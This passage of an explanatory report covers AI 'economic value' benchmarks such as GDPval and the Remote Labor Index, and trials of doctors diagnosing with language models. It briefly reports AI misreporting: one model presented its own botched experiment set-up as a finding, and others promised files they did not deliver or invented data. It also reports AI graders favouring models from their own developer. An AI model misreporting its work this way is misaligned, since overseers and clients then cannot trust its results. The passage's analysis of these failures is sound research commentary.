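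Patwardhan and colleagues say that a task takes an expert seven hours on average, though their tables give 8.6 hours for the whole set and 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks they released publicly. A few very long tasks pull up the averages, and half of the released tasks take five hours or less. The scores in the paper come only from these 220 tasks, so a model's score for any one occupation, such as lawyers, is based on five tasks.

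Human graders who worked in the relevant occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, because the models' work had recognisable traits. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

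The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader found the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Epoch AI shows two figures from the public leaderboard, one for wins alone and one for wins plus ties, so readers may want to check which one a headline uses.

Experts often disagreed about which product was better. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. They calculated the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders tossed coins. Random disagreement moves every model's win-or-tie rate towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

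### Scores, strengths and failures

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The newsletter Towards AI's *TAI #183* gives rates for OpenAI's models: 12.4% for GPT-4o, 38.8% for GPT-5, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 came out only a few months after GPT-5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

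By late 2025, a model given a clear request and the right files could produce a document that experts in the field liked at least as much as a fellow professional's in about seven out of ten GDPval comparisons. Towards AI concludes that AI has gone from a "skilled intern" to a "senior manager" on many knowledge tasks, but the scores don't support the comparison to a senior manager. A senior manager decides what work needs doing and whom to trust with it, whereas GDPval's tasks were defined in advance.

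In 2025, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors and occupations. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout matters, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. Win rates were highest for tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and they fell steadily as tasks got longer.

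Patwardhan and colleagues also sorted the graders' reasons for preferring the professional's work. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and didn't deliver it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

Some of these failures were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the team told the model to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. An office could write such instructions once and reuse them for every job, so this part of a professional's care is codified knowledge.

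The team asked more experts how bad GPT-5's work was in the cases where it had lost to a professional's. They rated about 29% of these drafts as unfit for use, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, the draft was usable but weaker than the professional's.

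Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its drafts were unfit for use and almost 2% were catastrophic. A law firm would soon dismiss a junior lawyer whose drafts endangered a client one time in fifty, but it could still use GPT-5's drafts if it paid someone to catch the dangerous ones reliably.

### What a draft saves once an expert has checked it

GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times faster than the professionals and at 1/474 of the cost. Such figures mean little without the cost of checking, so Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what happens if an expert reviews the model's draft, accepts it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task from scratch. The expected time per task is

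M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time the expert takes to review the draft, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes, w is 39% and H is 404 minutes. The expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft and redoes 61% of the tasks, which adds 246 minutes on average. The total is 360 minutes, a saving of 44 minutes or 11%. The same calculation for money gives $307 instead of $361. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of comparisons that the model wins, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 is almost identical to its published win-or-tie rate, so ties probably count as good enough.

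The table below applies the formula to other review times and win rates. The first two rows use the paper's figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The other rows are hypothetical and keep GPT-5's drafting time.

| Win rate | Review time (minutes) | Expected time per task (minutes) | Time saved compared with 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 109 | 464 | −60 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 109 | 360 | 44 |
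| 39% | 30 | 281 | 123 |
| 39% | 200 | 451 | −47 |
| 70.9% | 109 | 231 | 173 |
| 70.9% | 30 | 152 | 252 |
| 100% | 109 | 113 | 291 |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been quicker working alone. Each ten-point rise in the win rate saves about 40 minutes, because the expert redoes one task fewer in every ten. Cutting a minute from the review saves a minute on every task, since the expert checks good and bad drafts alike. A model twice as fast as GPT-5 would save only another two minutes. If a model never lost, review would take up almost all of the remaining time, so checking becomes a larger share of the work as models improve.

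The estimate depends on several debatable assumptions. One is the time an expert needs alone, which the professionals reported themselves and reviewers checked. If the average is 9.5 hours, as in the paper's table for the same 220 tasks, GPT-5 saves 109 minutes per task, or 19%. The estimate also assumes a stricter rule for rejecting drafts than most offices would use. If the expert redid only the 18% of drafts that were unfit for use and accepted the weaker but usable ones, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes.

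Review time is harder to estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues based it on the graders, who could compare the model's work with a professional's version. An expert who checks a real draft has no such version and may need longer, though an expert who knows the client may need less time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the newest Claude model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts, which makes its weaknesses harder to describe. They are probably also harder to spot, so review could take longer even as the win rate rises.

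Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate the savings if the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. With GPT-5, the work becomes 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper than without the model, compared with 1.12 and 1.18 if the expert asks only once. But the calculation gives every new draft the same 39% chance of success. If the model instead always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, its average win rate would be the same, but new drafts would never help, and each would take the expert another 109 minutes to review. Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate is too pessimistic, because the expert would correct the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. Which effect is larger depends on how often a model's second attempt fixes what was wrong with the first.

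The formula's largest omission is the cost of bad drafts that get through. It assumes that the expert catches every one, but reviewers sometimes follow a model's wrong output. If they missed one in five of GPT-5's catastrophic drafts, about one task in 270 would go out with such an error. The average saving of $54 per task would then disappear if a catastrophe cost more than about $15,000. That may be a reasonable risk for a retail sales forecast, but clearly not for a diagnosis or the purchase of a company.

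### Whole projects from the freelance market

Each GDPval task calls for a single product and comes with clear instructions. The Remote Labor Index tests models on whole projects that clients commissioned from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, graphic design, data analysis and web development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work and cost more than $140,000. According to Scale AI, which developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

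The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. This is equivalent to a win-or-tie rate, but the scores are far lower. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier. Progress has been fast, but Fable 5 still fell short on about 200 of the 240 projects.

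GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but in only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The length of the work can't explain much of this gap, because success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. The kind of work probably explains more. Many of the index's freelance projects require 3D modelling, video or audio, so the model has to operate specialist software and then see or hear whether the result is good. Most lawyers and consultants produce documents, which are closer to the GDPval tasks, so the low automation rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't mean that their work is safe from automation.

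The Center for AI Safety gave the models generous conditions. Each had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over 30 professional programs and, if needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent played a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Fable 5's full budget would be three quarters of what the freelancer earned on a project of median value, whereas model costs in GDPval were negligible.

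One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but up close it had crude prongs that no professional would have delivered. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased, and would have discovered the problem only when the builders needed measurements.

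### Why people still do the grading

The fake bathroom picture also shows why it is risky to let a model do the grading. A grader has to open the 3D file to find the problem, and models are still weak at using 3D software. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI grader can therefore help show which of two models is better, but its scores may greatly exaggerate how much work a model can do.

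OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. But the grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect this is because of models' known tendency to favour their own answers, and they still recommend using human experts as graders. A company that uses one model to approve another model's work has the same problem, especially when both come from the same developer.

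### Unguided work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested six models on its own regular work, for which its employees knew exactly what a good result looked like (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. The models received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help.

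On average, the leading models' work met 65% of the requirements for human employees, but Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Work that meets most of its requirements can still be useless if it fails an essential one. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

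Here the model failed to tell whether a result was good. A researcher would be suspicious if a fifth of the runs came back empty, and would check the set-up before drawing conclusions. Claude Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake in graphic design. It had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed so much into one chart that the chart communicated nothing, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

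The test also becomes harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated this step in its daily work. Because the easiest tasks are removed, the average score could barely change even as models take over more work. Hong's November finding that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for employees applied to the work that Epoch had not yet handed over to models.

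In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. Epoch's test supports their view, but it covers only 11 tasks at one organisation, and the people who set the standard also do the jobs being tested.

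### Finishing half the time and nearly always

A model that succeeds half of the time can be very useful to an expert, but only if the expert can quickly tell which results are good. METR measures how long people need for a set of tasks, then estimates how a model's chance of success changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. A hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. A headline would mention the 16 hours, but even 3 hours would be too long for a firm that wanted to hand over work without checking it, because the model would still fail at one in five tasks of that length.

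Small differences in reliability compound over a long job. Buying a company involves at least six tasks, and a mistake in an early one can spoil the rest. If a model did each task correctly half the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole job right less than 2% of the time. At 90% per task it would succeed 53% of the time, and at 99%, 94% of the time. This is a good reason for LEXI's review gates, where lawyers can correct an error before the next step builds on it.

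Time horizons work well only if longer tasks are harder for models. This is roughly true in coding, and it was true for GDPval in 2025. But on the Remote Labor Index, the models' success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed increased, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a horizon. The models could not do some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. A manager who gives short tasks to AI and long ones to staff could therefore easily assign work to the wrong one.

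### How a benchmark could test judgement itself

GDPval and the other tests measure judgement only indirectly, through the quality of a finished product. A more direct test could have models choose between two research proposals and compare their choices with those of experts. METR made a similar comparison of how models and people score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse.

Such a test would need many pairs of proposals. Suppose a model agreed with the experts on 60 pairs out of 100. Random guessing would usually agree with them on 40 to 60, so the result would be barely distinguishable from luck. The researchers would also have to measure how often experts agree with each other, because 60% is poor if experts agree 95% of the time and good if they agree 65% of the time.

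Even a large test of this kind would measure agreement with experts, whose choices may be poor. It can take years to find out which proposals lead to good research, and Kahneman and Klein would expect experts' intuition to be weak when feedback is so slow. If the experts follow the same research fashions, a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Results from one field of research would also be weak evidence about judgement in law or medicine.

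### What the tests leave out

In GDPval, someone had already decided what the work should achieve. The graders found that 89% of the published tasks gave about as much detail as a real assignment would, though an expert often has to get that detail from a client first. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by shortening the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. Human professionals did not do the shortened tasks, so it isn't clear how much worse they would have done.

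GDPval also excludes tasks that require much tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. Such tasks make up a large part of a family doctor's or divorce lawyer's working day. For example, a divorce client may say that they want the house when they really want their children to stay at the same school, and the lawyer has to notice this before drafting anything. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this ability either, because the models worked from a written brief.

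Graders also take no risk when they choose a model's work. Experts may prefer a model's contract in a blind comparison without being willing to sign it, and nobody will sue them if a clause turns out to be defective. A firm may therefore insist on doing the work itself even when a model has a high win-or-tie rate, which is consistent with Gao and Huang's finding that people rate many feasible activities as risky.

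Graders may also overlook errors that nobody asked them to look for. They judge both products against the request, so if neither the model nor the professional notices that the target company's largest customer is about to leave, the omission doesn't affect the result. The professional's product is the standard even when it is wrong, a possibility that Patwardhan and colleagues' cost estimate also doesn't account for. A better test would hide a serious problem in the files, leave it out of the request, and count how often models and professionals mention it. Professionals might do badly too, since they are busy and usually answer only the question they were asked.

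## Trials of experts deciding with a model's help

Benchmarks such as GDPval compare professionals' work with a model's, but in most hospitals and law firms the professional uses the model and then makes the decision. Researchers can measure what the professional contributes by giving the same test to people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. If people using the model beat both other groups, the result is called human-AI complementarity. If they beat only the people working alone, the model has helped them, but the employer would have done at least as well on that test by using the model's answers unchanged.

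### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that included all three measurements. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Because the experiments used different scoring units, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the difference between two average scores into an effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual scores typically lie from the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

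| Comparison | Effect size | Difference on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 6.4 points better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | 2.3 points worse |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 4.6 points better |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | 5.4 points worse |

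AI usually helped people, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is partly due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the last row.

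In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, and the participants for both came from the same pool and used the same interface. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If that is right, experts become worse at checking a model as it overtakes them.

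About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and in these the combination did worse than the stronger partner alone. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. For lawyers, the losses may therefore apply more to rating a risk than to drafting a report. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments split the work in advance and gave each side the parts that suited it.

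Most of these experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 with simpler systems therefore remained. It looks larger, but the margins of error overlap, and the new estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so few of them probably tested the strongest current models.

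### Doctors with and without a chatbot

Medicine suits these trials better than contract law because many cases have a known diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4. For every case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored each part without knowing which group the answer came from. The team also ran every case through GPT-4 three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand.

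Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested how doctors decide what to do about a patient's condition. Such decisions call for expert judgement. For example, a patient with a two-centimetre lump in the lung may need a biopsy at once if they are unlikely to come back, or only repeated scans if they don't have long to live. The 92 doctors worked through five cases, receiving the facts in stages. A panel of experts agreed on the marking scheme in advance.

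In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers trained 60 doctors in Pakistan to use AI, then randomly gave half of them access to a language model. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases, and experts graded their reasoning much as in Goh and colleagues' trial.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a chatbot certified for medical use in the EU. In the trial, 82 doctors from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three patients from published case reports. One patient was a 61-year-old man with hearing loss, joint pain and red eyes, who had Cogan syndrome. An answer counted as correct if the diagnosis the doctor considered most likely matched the published one.

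| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and testing decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis by doctors trained to use AI, Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Rheumatic diseases, Germany and Norway | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Scores can't be compared across rows because each team used its own cases and marking scheme. In every row, doctors with the model scored no higher than the model alone. In the two trials where the model scored far higher than unaided doctors, doctors who could use it still scored well below it. The 83% figure is the assisted doctors' average plus the model's lead of 11.5 points.

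In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher than those without it, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unaided doctors after adjustment. That lead is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 2 to 30 points, because it rests on three attempts at each of six cases. One possible reason the doctors gained so little from GPT-4 is that many didn't know how to use it. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used such a model at most once, and the doctors had to write their own prompts. Goh and colleagues suggest training.

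The trial in Pakistan can't measure what training adds, because all of the doctors had received it. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same model to trained and untrained doctors. The doctors with a model scored 27.5 points higher than their colleagues after adjustment, which measures the value of having the model. The unaided doctors in Pakistan also scored far lower than those in the American trial, which left more room for a model to raise scores.

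The marking schemes probably also favour models because they reward thoroughness. A model can always write out the evidence for and against three diagnoses, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may know a relevant fact and leave it out. In the trial on treatment decisions, longer answers earned more points, and adjusting for length reduced the advantage of doctors with GPT-4 from 6.5 to 3.7 points. The graders also took no points off for wrong answers. The answers written with GPT-4 were not noticeably safer, as the researchers judged 7.7% of them capable of causing severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the others.

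In the rheumatology trial, the benefit was speed. Doctors with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others, and were about as accurate. With only three cases, though, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. A bigger concern is that doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy after they consulted the chatbot. They went from being right 22% of the time to 33%, while their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%. The research team also saw signs that doctors relied on the chatbot too much.

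One trial did find complementarity. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) compared medical students with and without a language model. According to an earlier preprint of the study, students with the model were more accurate than both the other students and the model alone. This is surprising, because students are presumably worse than doctors at spotting a model's mistakes. They may have compensated by taking longer, as they spent 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 for students without the model. In the trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than those without it, and they did at least as well as the model alone.

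A model's help can be useful even if experts who use it do worse than the model would alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to diagnose five patients, using either the internet alone or the internet and a model called RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, those with RaDaR were 21 percentage points more accurate. Few doctors have seen many rare diseases, so most are working outside their expertise when they diagnose one. A hospital with no specialist to ask would care more about the 21-point improvement than about whether RaDaR alone could do even better.

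### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

A doctor who sees a model's answer can fall short of the model by rejecting its good advice or by accepting its bad advice. The most detailed study of rejected advice is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), who are not the Agrawal team that wrote the economic models of judgement. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI system's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and its only input was the X-ray. An abnormality counted as present if five experienced chest radiologists put its probability above 50% on average.

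The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved theirs closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes, one of which was giving too little weight to the AI. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI's result is ten times as likely in a patient who has the abnormality as in one who doesn't. If the two judgements were independent, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 71%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both. With these weights, the estimate rises only to 35%.

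The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose that 15% of patients have a certain abnormality, and that for one patient the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's is 30%. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes more suspicious. But the AI's estimate is lower than the radiologist's for the same X-ray, which is more likely a reason to be less suspicious. This explains why the AI's help made radiologists more accurate when it gave an abnormality a very low probability and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain.

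On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information that the AI's did not. Since the radiologists could not combine the AI's estimates with their own knowledge properly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. They also calculate that if radiologists learned to avoid these mistakes, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI.

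Researchers study the effect of bad advice by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received sound advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

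The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but the comparison group received correct advice, which raises scores, so some of the 14-point gap may come from that help. The same limitation applies to an experiment with 27 radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to win their trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With right suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong, which is a concern for any firm that relies on a senior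 reviewer to catch a model's mistakes.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the problem by recording each doctor's own answer first. Their 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They then saw the answer of a system called CORA, which uses the open model Llama 4 Scout and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. The published counts allow a comparison with two hypothetical doctors, one who always accepts CORA's answer and one who always knows whether to trust it:

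| Who decides | Correct out of 736 decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors who see CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| A doctor who always accepts CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| A doctor who always knows which answer to trust | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors kept their own right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong. But they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, in 61 of them because they stuck to their own mistake. Overall, they got 36 fewer decisions right than CORA. They got only 17 decisions wrong by accepting bad advice, so rejecting good advice led to far more errors. Accepting bad advice can still be harmful, since changing a right answer to a wrong one may be dangerous.

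The same figures suggest when a reviewer is worth having. These doctors corrected about 34% of CORA's wrong answers and spoiled about 10% of its right ones. At those rates, they would improve a model that is right less than about 76% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. The rates would surely change with a different model. Doctors who knew that a model was nearly always right would probably reject its advice less often, and its few mistakes might be harder to notice. But the calculation shows why the pooled experiments found gains from weak AI and losses from strong AI. As a model improves, experts have fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil.

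Doctors were more likely to switch to CORA's answer when they thought a source supported it, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, the doctor switched in 93 of 121 cases where a source seemed to support CORA and in 17 of 50 where none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA and in 2 of 25 where none did. The numbers in this second comparison are small, but the gap is large. Lawyers using systems like LEXI could also accept a wrong answer because a supporting passage looks convincing.

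Warnings can help doctors who use a model's recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the planted-error test with 72 trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of other families. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may be worse at spotting ChatGPT's own mistakes because they may make the same ones.

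### Whether written cases flatter the model

In all of these trials, someone had already recorded the patient's condition as text or an image. Goh and colleagues' cases contained the history, examination and laboratory results from the patient's first assessment. The team had replaced some telltale technical terms with plain descriptions, such as a purple, red, lacy rash, so that the wording wouldn't give away the diagnosis. But a doctor had still noticed the rash, thought it worth recording and decided which tests to order. If much of a doctor's skill lies in that work, a written case tests only the rest of that skill, and the model's 92% is weak evidence of how it would do on a ward.

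Some of Chen and colleagues' results support this objection. Their model found the right diagnosis for 67% of the patients at one Beijing hospital when it had the doctors' full notes, but for 35% when it had only a standardised list of symptoms. The notes, which doctors wrote, evidently contain clues that the list leaves out. The researchers also followed patients over several visits to see which new information corrected the model's wrong answers. Only new scans and procedures, which doctors had decided to order, made a measurable difference. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their errors by 4%. A current language model could read that history too, but it can't notice that a patient winces when they turn over. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports a similar reservation from Brodeur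 and colleagues, whose study of a language model appeared in Science in 2026. They point out that clinical decisions also depend on interpreting images and assessing patients at the bedside, which are hard for current systems.

In the trial on treatment decisions, where the facts arrived in steps, GPT-4 alone did no better than the doctors who used it. This would be expected if complete, tidy cases make models look better than they are. But the doctors did not choose which questions to ask, because the case writers had fixed the order of the facts. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of trials with doctors, also lists differences in the type of task, the scoring and the way doctors used the model as possible reasons why the two GPT-4 trials had different results.

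Chen and colleagues also have the strongest evidence against the objection that test cases are tidied into puzzles with a solution. For 113 patients who eventually received a rare diagnosis, they gave the model the hospital's unedited records visit by visit, as they stood at the time. In 61% of the cases, the model included the right disease in a list of up to ten before a doctor had written down a suspicion of it, and the average lead over all the patients was 1.9 months. The test still favours the model. A list of ten gives it many chances to be right, and all the patients had a rare disease, so the figures don't show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone with a common one.

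The objection therefore weakens the claim that models diagnose better than doctors, but it can't explain why doctors do worse than the model on the same written case even when they can see the model's answer. On a ward, the doctor would know more than the model, and in the pooled experiments, combining people with AI improved results in that situation. But doctors might not use this advantage well. When the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw the clinical history, they had information that the AI lacked, and the AI's estimates still did not make them more accurate.

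Newer studies come closer to a real consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received spoken suggestions from an AI while questioning the patient, and the researchers again found a sign of over-reliance. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), eight doctors divided 150 simulated consultations in Polish among themselves, and models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 also attempted them. No doctor worked with a model, so the study can show which does better alone but not whether they would do better together.

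## Trials of speed, quality and learning among juniors and experts

The trials with doctors mostly tested whether a single decision was right. Employers also want to know how much work people get through with AI, how good that work is, and whether people who rely on AI keep learning. Researchers have studied these questions in customer support, writing, consulting and programming. In most of the early studies, the least experienced workers gained the most.

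### Who gained in the early studies

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant at different times. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. They think the assistant passed on the methods of the best workers, which would explain why it helped those workers so little. The rollout was not randomised, so the estimate is less secure than one from a randomised trial.

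In a field experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the weakest fifth of the customer-service workers followed the AI's suggestions in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth.

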